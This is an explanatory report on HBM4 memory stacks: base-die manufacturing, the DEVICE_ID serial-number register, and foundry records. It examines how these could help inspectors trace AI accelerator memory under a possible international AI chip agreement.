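# Identity and verification features in HBM4 memory: serial numbers, physical fingerprints and attestation in the base die

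## What an HBM stack is and why inspectors might want to trace it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several chips stacked on top of one another that work as a single part. The chips are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the same basic technology as a laptop's main memory, but HBM sits right beside the processor and connects to it through a very large number of wires. The Korean memory maker SK hynix developed the idea with the chip designer AMD and produced the first HBM chip in December 2013, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an analysis of US export controls. The first product to use HBM, in 2015, was a graphics chip mainly for video games. AI has since come to dominate the HBM market. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that all leading AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models,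 now use HBM.

These processors spend much of their time waiting for data. A language model rereads its parameters from memory for every word or word fragment it produces, so memory speed often determines the speed of the whole system.

### The package from the bottom up

What buyers call an AI chip is a package of several chips. The substrate, at the bottom, is a small board of organic material that connects the package to the server's circuit board. The interposer sits on top of the substrate and is a thin layer, often of silicon, that carries very fine wiring. The host (the processor that does the computing) and the HBM stacks sit next to each other on the interposer.

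HBM needs an interposer because it has so many wires. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needs more than 1,000 to reach the host, and Patel and colleagues explain that neither a circuit board nor a package substrate can fit that many into the space. HBM4 doubles the data connections to 2,048. The stacks also have to sit directly against the edge of the host to reduce delay and energy use, and because space along that edge is limited, manufacturers stack the memory vertically. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* gives Nvidia's B100 as a typical layout, with two large processor dies (a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry) and four HBM stacks along the edges of each, for a total of eight.

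Some packages use small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. In 2026, JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, was also close to finishing a variant with 512 faster connections instead of 2,048. That variant can sit directly on the organic substrate, with no interposer under the memory.

An HBM stack has a base die at the bottom and DRAM dies above it, usually eight or twelve, with up to sixteen in HBM4. Metal-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between dies. Only the top die can do without them. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a stack that the company's analysts took out of a recent Nvidia accelerator and cut open. It had twelve Micron DRAM dies of 24 gigabits each, 36 gigabytes in all, on top of a logic base die, and was less than a millimetre tall.

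The base die sits between the DRAM dies and the rest of the system. It routes signals from the contacts on its underside to the right DRAM die, drives them strongly enough to cross the interposer, and is the natural place for the circuits that test the stack and work around broken connections. The standard has not always required a base die. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015) labels it an "Optional Base 'Logic' Die". A maker may add one for "signal redistribution and other functions" and may move onto it logic that would otherwise sit on the DRAM dies, but neither is required or prohibited. The 2015 text describes a test port, a repair scheme and a calibration step for the output drivers as features of the whole memory device, and lets the maker decide which die handles them.

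The 2015 standard specifies how a stack behaves towards its host but little about what else the base die may contain. A maker could therefore include or omit an identity circuit there without breaking the standard. Adding one has become more practical with HBM4, because most suppliers now build the base die on a logic process, which leaves more room for extra circuits than a DRAM process does.

### What inspectors would be checking

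No international agreement on AI hardware exists yet, but several groups have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed draft on chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. Each state would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities declared to a common technical body. Within 120 days, it would also hand over a register of the location, type and quantity of its AI chips, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory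 and cover HBM fabrication, among other steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

Under the scheme, states declare their accelerators, and inspectors check the declarations and look for undeclared accelerators. Checking the declarations is easier. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that inspectors pick identifiers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing, the probability that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5 percent missing, a sample of 60 chips gives a 95 percent chance of detection, and the required sample is nearly the same whether the site holds ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

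Sampling from a list cannot find a chip that was never on it, though, and the number of chips in question is large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

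### Why trace the memory

One argument for including memory in a register of accelerators is that few companies make it. According to AI Frontiers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production. The first two are headquartered in South Korea and the third in the United States, so those two governments could together have a lot of influence over the supply.

Another reason is that HBM is made in a separate factory and joins the host only at packaging, so inspectors can compare the number of stacks delivered with the number of accelerators reported. Suppose a packaging plant receives 8 million stacks and builds accelerators with eight stacks each. If it reports 800,000 accelerators, 1.6 million stacks are unaccounted for. AI Frontiers uses the same arithmetic to estimate production from memory supply. Based on reports that Chinese companies stockpiled some 13 million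 Samsung stacks before US controls took effect, it calculates that Huawei could build about 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators. However, the check depends on accurate scrap records. In a separate estimate of Chinese output, the same analysis assumes that three in ten packaged chips fail, and at that rate a plant could hide many good stacks by reporting them as scrap.

Memory can also be moved separately from the accelerator it came with. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that HBM which the US had barred from China was still arriving there on other chips, and that buyers were desoldering it for reuse. A register that covered only accelerators would miss this, because an old accelerator could be recorded as scrap while its eight stacks went into a new, undeclared one. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids unauthorised salvage of components, but that ban seems hard to enforce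 for memory without a way to recognise individual stacks.

The case for tracing HBM has limits. Memory does not compute, and Scher and colleagues themselves treat operations per second as the more important measure of a chip. An evader who cannot get good HBM can use an older generation and accept a slower machine. The number of makers may not stay small either, given the news from China discussed below.

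### Diversion and undeclared production

Hidden accelerators, and the memory in them, can come from diversion, in which a registered stack ends up with a user unknown to inspectors, or from undeclared production, in which someone makes stacks that are never registered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that anyone trying to get around a chip registry would need large-scale smuggling or fabrication.

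Baker divides diversion and undeclared production of AI chips into narrower cases, which also apply to memory. Diversion can happen at a data centre or a warehouse, in transit between them, or at a plant that claims to have destroyed old chips. Undeclared production can happen at a secret fab (a chip factory), on secret machines inside a known fab, or at a known fab that reports less than it makes.

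A reliable identity in every stack helps inspectors investigate diversion, but only after they have found a stack in the wrong place. They can then look up where it should have been and perhaps learn who lost it.

A stack's identity is much less useful for detecting undeclared production, because the register has no entry to match it against. It can help indirectly if the agreement treats every stack without a valid identity as contraband, but someone still has to obtain the hardware and examine it. Evidence of a secret producer is more likely to come from other sources. Baker lists purchases of chipmaking materials, checks on what leaves the factory gate, and satellite images of construction. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. Their argument does not apply to a known fab that under-reports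 its output, since under-reporting needs no new building, and the fab's owner also assigns the stacks' serial numbers.

### Three kinds of opponent

Whether an identity feature works depends on who is trying to defeat it. Three levels of opponent are enough for most purposes, and each opponent can do everything the previous one can.

**A smuggler** buys genuine hardware, forges paperwork and moves boxes, but does not alter chips. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a recent example. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of Nvidia-based servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. As in earlier cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records long afterwards. Even a plain serial number is of some use against a smuggler if somebody reads it.

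A company with its own engineers can open packages, remove stacks, rewrite firmware and build circuits that return false answers. According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025, so that the parts appeared to comply with export rules and the memory could be easily removed in China. That route seems to have closed since.

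**A state with its own fabs** can also make memory, copy the design of a base die, and order its companies to help. China is the obvious case. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, had begun to produce HBM3E in small quantities. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that still only 20 to 30 percent of the parts work, but a state that wants hidden accelerators badly enough can tolerate such low yields.

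An agreement between rival powers has to hold at the third step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets that standard, requiring verification to be effective "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". When Scher and colleagues estimate how long secure chip mechanisms would take to develop, they assume a slightly milder opponent, a capable state that may try to cheat but would face severe consequences if caught. Such a state might not attack an identity feature it could break if the attempt carried a real risk of leaving traces.

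### Fuses, hashes, signatures and certificates

Four basic tools come up in almost every proposal for chip identity.

A **fuse** is an element on a chip that the maker can set once and never unset, so it keeps one bit of data even without power. Under the 2015 JEDEC text, HBM stacks already read fuses at every start-up and apply the settings they hold, including permanent repairs to broken connections. Fuses can also hold a serial number or a secret key, though any left unset can be set later, changing the stored value, unless the design locks them.

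A **hash** is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a fixed public procedure computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check that they hold the same firmware by comparing its hashes, which are only a few dozen characters long.

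A **public-key signature** uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers, called the private key and the public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot use that key to produce a new one. A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but does not by itself show which chip held it.

A **certificate** is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or part. A memory maker could sign one for each stack, and an inspector could then check millions of stacks with only the maker's public key. The inspector has to trust the maker, though, because a maker with an undeclared production line can also sign certificates for the stacks it makes there.

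## Who makes and designs the base die since HBM4

Base dies are moving to logic processes, but as of December 2026 only one of the three large memory makers depends on another company's logic fab for HBM4. SK hynix buys its base dies from an outside foundry, so it cannot build a stack without a second company's factory, and inspectors would have two sets of production records to compare. Samsung gets its base dies from its own foundry division. Micron still makes them on its own memory lines but plans to switch in 2027 with HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4.

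### Maker by maker

Up to HBM3E, memory makers produced base dies on their own DRAM lines, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025), which summarises Korean press reports. Samsung may be a partial exception, because ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live account of a company talk, mentions an "older logic process" for Samsung's earlier base dies.

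SK hynix (2024) announced in April 2024 that it would develop HBM4 with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry, starting with the base die. 헤럴드경제's *SK하이닉스, 차세대 HBM ‘베이스 다이’ 인텔에도 맡긴다* (2026), an article in the Korean business daily Herald Economy, reports that SK hynix's current HBM4 has a base die made on TSMC's 12-nanometre (nm) process. (These labels name process generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and no longer measure any feature of the chip.) It also reports that the base die costs three to four times as much as one of the DRAM dies above it. In a stack with twelve DRAM dies, that would be 20 to 25 percent of the cost of the silicon. This roughly fits an estimate in the Korean press, relayed by TrendForce, that TSMC's dies could make up as much as 20 percent of SK hynix's HBM4 production costs.

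The price gives SK hynix a reason to look for a second supplier. The same Herald Economy article, published on 31 August 2026, reported that the company was considering Intel's foundry business for some HBM4E base dies. SK hynix said it was not. Two weeks later, *SK Hynix May Tap Intel's Ohio Fab To Make Memory Chips* (Lilly, 2026) relayed a report of talks about a wider manufacturing partnership in the United States. Neither report suggests that Intel makes base dies for SK hynix today.

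Samsung (2026) announced on 12 February 2026 that it had begun mass production of HBM4 with a 4 nm logic base die. It later confirmed that its HBM4E also uses a 4 nm base die from Samsung Foundry. Samsung's memory therefore depends on a logic fab, but Samsung owns that fab. According to Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of a Korean newspaper report, Samsung has agreed to use TSMC's 3 nm process for the base die of NVHBM, Nvidia's custom memory. Samsung plans to keep using its own production for standard HBM and for other customers' custom products.

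Micron is the clearest exception to the premise. Wccftech's *Micron Ships Industry’s Fastest 11 Gbps HBM4 Modules, Talks TSMC Partnership* quotes its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, describing the HBM4 base die as "in-house advanced CMOS". CMOS is the type of circuit used in nearly all modern chips. TrendForce attributes Micron's decision to make the die in-house to cost. For HBM4E, Micron will use TSMC for both standard and custom base dies. TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026) reports that a Micron executive confirmed this in May 2026 and said the first HBM4E product would follow the JEDEC standard.

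| Memory maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die | NVHBM base die (press reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC, reportedly 12 nm or 3 nm depending on the product | Nvidia has asked for TSMC, 3 nm |
| Samsung | Samsung Foundry, 4 nm | Samsung Foundry, 4 nm | TSMC, 3 nm; Samsung Foundry as a possible reserve |
| Micron | Micron, DRAM process | TSMC | Nvidia has asked for TSMC, 3 nm |

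### Why the base die moved

The base die has to route all of HBM4's 2,048 data connections between the DRAM dies and the host. Micron makes its HBM4 base die on a DRAM process, so Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4, HBM4E* seems to overstate the difficulty when it calls doing this properly on such a process "close to impossible". Micron's HBM4 runs at 11 gigabits per second per connection, according to Wccftech. The JEDEC standard requires 8, and Samsung's part, which has a 4 nm base die, reaches 11.7. A DRAM process can evidently still produce a competitive HBM4 base die, though Micron's plans for HBM4E suggest that it does not expect this to last.

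Speed and power are better explanations. Transistors made on a DRAM process are flat, while those made on an advanced logic process are thin fins that stand up from the silicon, with the controlling electrode wrapped around them. This gives better control over the current, so the transistor can switch quickly at a lower voltage. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025) reports that TSMC's 12 nm process lowers the base die's operating voltage from 1.1 to 0.8 volts. The energy needed to switch a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so this change alone would cut that energy to about (0.8/1.1)² ≈ 53 percent. The reported overall gain is smaller, about 1.5 times the efficiency of a DRAM process. TSMC expects twice the efficiency from its 3 nm process, which runs at 0.75 volts.

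Signals also have to cross the base die, from the vias that lead up into the DRAM to the interface at the edge. Small amplifiers called repeaters keep them strong enough along the way. Samsung's figures, as described by ServeTheHome, show the repeaters' power use and delay falling with each newer process. All of this matters to buyers such as Nvidia and AMD, whose performance demands, according to analysts cited by TrendForce, had outgrown DRAM processes. Any benefit to inspectors would be a side effect, since none of these reasons concerns security or identity.

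### What a logic process adds for identity circuits

The most obvious benefit of a newer process is space. A base die has to be about as large as the DRAM dies that rest on it. In standard HBM, its largest block is the PHY, the circuits that send and receive signals on the link to the host, and most of the die is passive wiring. A newer process shrinks the active circuits but not the die, which frees up silicon.

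At Hot Chips 2026, a chip industry conference, Samsung presented several ideas for this space. They included SRAM, a fast memory that needs no DRAM cells, to replace faulty cells in the dies above. Samsung also proposed sensors for temperature, voltage and ageing, and self-test circuits for the stack. A block that stores a key and signs messages with it would be a modest addition compared with some of these. But ServeTheHome's account of the talk mentions no such block, and no plans for fuses or key storage.

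A logic process also makes it easier to buy the necessary circuits. Chip designers often license finished blocks from specialist companies, which offer fuse memories, key stores and encryption engines for the common foundry processes. A memory maker's private DRAM process has far fewer customers for such blocks, so the maker would probably have to design or adapt more of them itself. This would take time and money, and mistakes are more likely in a new security circuit than in one that many companies already use.

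However, some identity features did not need the move to a logic process. Stacks with DRAM-process base dies already had fuses, and forty fuses are enough to number a trillion stacks. HBM stacks already report a serial number through their DEVICE_ID register. Even a signing circuit may not strictly require a logic process. An inspector can easily wait a second for an answer, so the circuit can be slow, which allows it to be small. A logic process makes a strong identity feature cheaper and easier to design, but a determined memory maker could probably have built one earlier.

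### Standard and custom HBM

In standard HBM, the interface between the stack and the host follows the JEDEC specification, so Nvidia or AMD can design a host for it and buy stacks from any of the three makers. The memory controller, the circuit that turns a request for data into the sequence of commands the DRAM needs, sits on the host. Samsung describes the base die as handling only basic data and test functions.

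Custom HBM uses the same DRAM dies as standard HBM but puts them on a base die designed for a particular customer. Tom's Hardware describes two approaches. The simpler one keeps the JEDEC interface and adds circuits behind it, such as extra logic or a cache. A host could use such a stack like standard HBM, and the added circuits could include an identity feature. The more ambitious approach moves the memory controller into the base die and replaces the JEDEC interface with a private one. The private interface can be much narrower, which leaves room for more stacks around the host, but the stack then works only with hosts that have a matching interface.

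Samsung expects to send custom HBM samples to customers in 2027. With custom designs, inspectors could have to learn about more kinds of base die. Jung-ho Kim, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, has said that designing with Nvidia, with AMD and with Google are three different tasks (박, 2026, *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'*, iNews24). An identity feature that one customer orders would not automatically appear in another customer's stacks.

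### Nvidia's NVHBM

NVHBM is the most advanced plan of this sort for which details are public. Nvidia announced it in August 2026 as part of NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their own accelerators to Nvidia's data centre systems. The base die contains Nvidia's memory controller and a custom link to the host. Amazon's chip design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, is the first partner. Nvidia also intends to use the technology in its own future GPUs.

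Nvidia wants several memory makers to supply a single version of NVHBM and several accelerator companies to use it, whereas custom HBM is usually thought of as a product for one customer. In effect, NVHBM would be a second standard controlled by one company.

Nvidia promises up to 30 percent more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and 15 percent lower memory power, and says the PHY and its supporting circuits on the host will take up to 67 percent less area. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) argues that only the area figure can be checked, because it follows from the smaller number of connections. Nvidia has not disclosed the baseline for the other two, and HBM4E was not yet shipping when Nvidia made the comparison. The chip company Marvell had already specified a memory controller in the base die in December 2024.

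The private link could make diversion harder even without an identity feature. Desoldered HBM is easiest to reuse in a host with the same standard interface. Someone who removed an NVHBM stack would need a host with Nvidia's link or have to reproduce it. A state with good chip designers might be able to reproduce the link, but an ordinary smuggler could not.

Sources disagree about who will manufacture the NVHBM base die. Counterpoint Research wrote on 31 August that the three memory makers would manufacture it to Nvidia's design. In October, Business Standard carried a report that Nvidia had asked all three to use TSMC's process. In its own announcement, Nvidia said only that memory makers will validate and offer the product. The October version seems more likely for the silicon itself, because SK hynix has no advanced logic foundry, as 박 notes, and Micron is going to TSMC even for its standard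 HBM4E. Counterpoint may mean that the memory makers will supply the finished stack, in which case the two accounts largely agree. However, the October report relies on unnamed industry sources. It also says Samsung is studying whether its own foundry could take over some production if TSMC runs short of capacity.

Sources also disagree about who controls the design. Counterpoint describes Nvidia as the owner of the whole layer and the memory makers as contractors who build it to order. Nvidia says more diplomatically that it designed and validated the base die "with leading memory vendors". Yoon Ji-won, a KAIST researcher whom 박 interviewed, thinks memory makers still hold most of the initiative in custom HBM generally and customers are at the stage of making requests. Yoon warns that this could change if customers begin to design most of the base die's functions themselves. NVHBM looks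 like an early case of that, at least for the controller and the link.

Nvidia's two posts about NVHBM don't mention serial numbers, keys, attestation or any other identity or security feature. Both are promotional texts about speed, area and power, so the omission is only weak evidence that the chip will lack such features. But the posts give no basis for counting NVHBM as an existing plan for traceable memory.

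### Who could decide to add a feature

JEDEC could add an identity feature to the specification for standard HBM. Every host could then read the feature in the same way, whichever company made the stack. JEDEC's members, which include memory makers and their customers, would first have to agree on it, and this could take years. They have agreed on a security measure before, since HBM4 supports a defence against row-hammer attacks, in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that it changes bits in neighbouring rows. That defence protects data but does not identify the stack. JEDEC's standards are voluntary, and they do not cover a private link like Nvidia's.

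A memory maker could act alone and much sooner. It could add a feature to its next base die, as the 2015 JEDEC text allows, and connect it to the slow test port without changing the data channels. SK hynix would need TSMC to manufacture the new design, but not its permission to include an identity circuit. The feature would cover only that maker's stacks, and the three makers might well choose incompatible schemes. In custom HBM, the maker would also have to agree with its customer on who controls which part of the die. 박 quotes Yoon's advice that memory makers should define this division clearly. An identity circuit in the memory maker's part could stay the same from one customer to the next.

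An accelerator designer can add an identity feature most directly when it designs the base die itself. Nvidia could put one such feature into NVHBM, and it would appear in stacks from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The feature would also reach accelerators that compete with Nvidia's own, starting with Amazon's. According to Counterpoint Research, the chip designer MediaTek has also adopted NVLink Fusion and will offer it to its customers. Nvidia could make the decision alone, so this route would be fast. However, a rival state would have to trust an American company's design, and the feature would not cover stacks that use another base die.

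If more large customers do the same, the choice of foundry will narrow too. 박 reports that AMD and Broadcom may also ask for base dies from TSMC. TSMC would then manufacture a large share of the world's custom base dies, but it would work from its customers' designs and would not decide what goes into them. Governments could influence each of these decisions through regulation or purchasing rules. An agreement would probably have to rely on such measures, because none of the companies has an obvious commercial reason to make its memory easier for inspectors to trace.

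### Counting base-die wafers

When a foundry sells base dies to a memory maker, it creates a production record that the memory maker does not control. Sean (2026) calls the foundry wafer "a second invoice" in the market newsletter article *HBM Base Die, Explained*. Inspectors could use the foundry's record to check the memory maker's output. Each stack built on the foundry's dies needs one base die, so the number of working base dies the foundry delivers is an upper limit on the number of stacks. To exceed it secretly, the memory maker would need either the foundry's help or another source of dies.

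Turning this limit into an estimate of actual production is harder because some stacks fail during assembly. If a maker receives *W* wafers with *D* base dies each, a share *b* of those dies works, and each of *n* DRAM dies joins the stack successfully with probability *p*, then the expected number of good stacks is roughly

*W* × *D* × *b* × *p*^*n*.

As an illustration, suppose a maker has 10,000 wafers with 450 base dies each, all of them working. If each stack has twelve DRAM dies and each die has a 99 percent success rate, about 89 percent of the stacks survive. At 98 percent, only about 78 percent do. A maker that achieved 99 percent but reported 98 could hide some 460,000 stacks, enough for 57,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Inspectors would have trouble detecting such a small misstatement from records alone, especially as companies guard their yield figures closely. An agreement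 could require makers to keep failed stacks for inspectors to count and test, since these are much harder to fake than yield figures.

The check also loses most of its value when one company makes both the base die and the memory. Samsung's foundry and memory divisions keep separate records, but they answer to the same management. Inspectors have no outside foundry record for Micron's HBM4. TSMC is currently independent of the memory makers, and it wants to stay a logic foundry, according to TechNode's *TSMC reaffirms logic foundry focus after report on 3D DRAM plans* (2026). TSMC was responding to a report that it had begun planning to make DRAM, a move that would have weakened the check in the same way.

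Even if a foundry reported its die count honestly, the count would not show what sort of stack each die went into. Tom's Hardware expects that makers will be able to reuse HBM4 base dies in standard HBM4E, so dies from the same wafer could end up in products with different speeds and capacities. Base dies can also sit in a warehouse for months before assembly, so a single quarter's figures could differ for innocent reasons. Inspectors would need to track that stock and compare totals over a long period.

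Older generations are a larger gap, because HBM3E and earlier stacks generally have base dies from the memory makers' own lines. A foundry count would miss these stacks, including China's reported stockpile from Samsung. CXMT could also make its HBM3E base dies in-house. Moving to HBM4 would not necessarily force it to use a foundry, since Micron has managed without one, and if it did need one, it could look in China. Wafer counts at TSMC would therefore work best for makers that already sell through channels inspectors can see, and would reveal little about a state that builds its own supply chain.

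## Serial numbers: what HBM stacks already report

HBM stacks had serial numbers well before HBM4. JEDEC's 2015 standard requires every stack to have a DEVICE_ID register, a small store of bits on the chip that returns the memory's "unique identification code". An inspector could use this number to look up the stack in an official list. But the number doesn't prove the stack's identity, because a host can report a false one without anyone touching the memory.

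### What the register contains

DEVICE_ID is 82 bits long and has twelve fields. The table gives each field with a value for an invented stack.

| Bits | Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | Newer test features | 1 | Supported |
| 80 | Error correction | 1 | Supported |
| 79–76 | Memory density | 0100 | 8 gigabits |
| 75–72 | Maker | 0110 | SK hynix |
| 71–68 | Manufacturing site | 0010 | Site 2 in the maker's own code |
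| 67–60 | Year, counted from 2011 | 00000111 | 2018 |
| 59–52 | Week | 00010111 | Week 23 |
| 51–18 | Serial number | 00 0000 0000 0100 1100 0100 1011 0100 0000 | 5,000,000 |
| 17–16 | Addressing mode | 01 | Each channel works as two half-width channels |
| 15–8 | Working channels | 11111111 | All eight |
| 7 | Stack height | 1 | Eight DRAM dies |
| 6–0 | Model number | 0010011 | Model 19 in the maker's own code |

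The useful fields for tracing a stack are the maker, site, year, week and serial number, which together take up 58 bits. The other fields describe the product type or its condition. Makers choose their own site and model codes, so inspectors would need each company's list of codes to interpret them.

The 2015 text has codes for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron and reserves the other thirteen, so it has no code for CXMT. Nothing in the hardware would stop a maker from using another company's code.

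The standard also lets makers give each of the stack's eight channels its own ID, to identify the device in more detail. In the standard's example stack, each DRAM die serves two channels. A maker could use the channel IDs to record which DRAM dies went into which stack, though the standard does not call for this.

The maker also decides how to store the number, though fuses are the obvious choice. The test port cannot overwrite the number, because the signal that writes new values into other registers has no effect on DEVICE_ID.

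### Reading it through the test port

The host reads the register through the IEEE 1500 port, a serial test connection separate from the memory's data channels. The port has fifteen signals: seven inputs to the stack and eight outputs, one for each channel. To read the ID, the host sends a 12-bit instruction. Four bits select one channel or all of them, and the other eight select DEVICE_ID. The stack copies the ID into a shift register, a row of cells that moves its contents along one place per clock tick. The bits come out one at a time, starting with the lowest.

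The port's clock period must be at least 20 nanoseconds. Reading out the ID therefore takes at least 82 × 20 = 1,640 nanoseconds, or about 1.6 microseconds, and sending the instruction adds another quarter of a microsecond. This is slow for HBM but more than fast enough for an inspection.

Reading the ID does not disturb the memory. JEDEC lists DEVICE_ID among the instructions that a host may use at any time. The memory keeps its contents as long as the host continues to refresh it, which DRAM always requires, and the stack needs no reset afterwards. An operator therefore could not reasonably object that reading serial numbers would interrupt a training run. The host can also read the ID during start-up, about half a millisecond after the reset signal ends, so an accelerator could list the serial numbers of its memory stacks each time it boots.

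Getting the number out of the package is harder. On many chips, an inspector can attach a cheap adapter to a test connection on the circuit board, known as JTAG. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that HBM's port uses some of JTAG's signals but lacks the access port and control circuit that such an adapter needs. An inspector would normally have to read the number through the host, whose circuits operate the stack's port and whose software passes on the result. JEDEC's requirement applies only to the stack, so the accelerator's designer decides whether customers or inspectors can see the number.

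### HBM3 and HBM4

Public descriptions of the register in newer generations are less detailed. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM3) DRAM* (2025) is free, but readers have to sign up to download it. The same is true of most JEDEC standards, according to its *Global Standards for the Microelectronics Industry*, although non-members have to pay for some. The HBM3 and HBM4 texts are therefore obtainable but not openly posted, and the best open evidence comes from companies that sell verification models, which are software imitations of a memory chip that engineers use to test a host design before it is manufactured.

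There is good evidence that HBM3 stacks report a unique device ID. *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (Vatsal Patel, 2024) describes the IEEE 1500 port as part of every generation from the first HBM to HBM3, and includes a unique device ID in the information the port provides. The design-software company Cadence lists the Device ID instruction among the functions of its HBM3 model.

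HBM4 stacks very probably report a serial number too, though the evidence is less direct. Synopsys' *Verification IP for HBM* lists support for the IEEE 1500 port, but this does not by itself confirm that the ID register is present. TweakTown's *JEDEC releases HBM4 standard* reports that JEDEC designed HBM4 to work with existing HBM3 controllers. Dropping a required identification command would fit poorly with that aim. *Fast-Track Design Verification for AI Accelerators, GPUs & HPC Designs* (Kumar, 2026) describes the draft of the next generation, HBM5, as extending the port.

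At least two fields in the 2015 layout must have changed or been removed for HBM4. The 2015 layout has only eight bits for listing the working channels, and HBM4 has 32 channels, according to JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire. The layout's single bit for stack height cannot distinguish eight dies from twelve or sixteen. The serial number may also have a different length. Custom HBM with a private interface, such as NVHBM, may not follow the standard at all.

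### Are there enough numbers?

A 34-bit field has 2^34 = 17,179,869,184 possible values. If the whole industry made 50 million stacks a year and numbered them in order, the values would last more than 340 years.

Random numbering would produce duplicates much sooner, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. Among *n* stacks with random numbers from *N* possibilities, the probability of at least one repeat is about 1 − e^(−*n*²/2*N*). With 34-bit numbers, this probability reaches one half at about 154,000 stacks, enough for some 19,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Among ten million stacks, about 2,900 pairs would share a number.

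Inspectors can treat any repeated serial number as a sign of copying only if innocent repeats never happen. The standard describes the serial number as a "Unique ID per device" without specifying whether it must be unique across all makers and years. A maker could perhaps start again from zero each week and rely on the date field to tell the stacks apart. Inspectors should therefore compare all 58 identifying bits. Even then, if serial numbers were assigned at random, a site that made 100,000 stacks a week would produce about 15 repeats a year. The maker would have to check each new number against those it had already used.

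If a maker numbers its stacks in order, anyone who knows one valid number can guess others. If the maker instead spread ten million numbers at random over the whole range, only about one guess in 1,700 would match a real stack. Random numbers checked for repeats would be both unique and hard to guess.

If a maker numbers its stacks in sequence, inspectors can estimate how many it has produced. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks, and the same method would work here. If the numbering starts at 1 and inspectors obtain *k* stacks at random, the highest of them numbered *m*, a good estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. Twenty stacks with a highest number of 4.2 million would suggest a total of about 4.4 million. A maker that had declared 3 million would need to explain the difference. But a maker that expected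 the test could defeat it by giving its hidden stacks a separate range of numbers or reusing old ones.

### Chip IDs and the foundry's records

Processors and other logic chips often have a different kind of identifier, the electronic chip ID (ECID). It typically encodes the chip's manufacturing lot, the wafer within that lot, and the chip's position on the wafer. For example, TI's *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit ID that Texas Instruments programs into a chip during its first tests. Half of that ID consists of ten bits of the lot number, six for the wafer, and eight each for the vertical and horizontal coordinates.

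An ECID is unique without a counter or random number, because two dies cannot occupy the same place on a wafer. A valid ECID is also harder to invent, because two 8-bit coordinates allow 65,536 combinations and a wafer with 450 dies uses fewer than 1 percent of them. A forger can avoid this problem by copying a real ECID.

A base die from a foundry could have both an ECID and the DEVICE_ID serial number. The foundry would record the ECIDs of the working dies it delivered. After building and testing a stack, the memory maker would record the stack's serial number alongside the base die's ECID. Inspectors could then check that every finished stack contained a die the foundry had delivered, and that every delivered die was in a finished stack, in storage or in scrap.

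Counting wafers could easily miss good stacks that a maker reports as scrap. With linked records, a single recovered stack could show that the report was false, because its base die would be on the scrap list. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes a similar use of ordinary test records, which show how a test facility sorted each die and keep a history of every change to the file. A company that suspects an employee of shipping defective chips can search these records for unaccounted-for dies.

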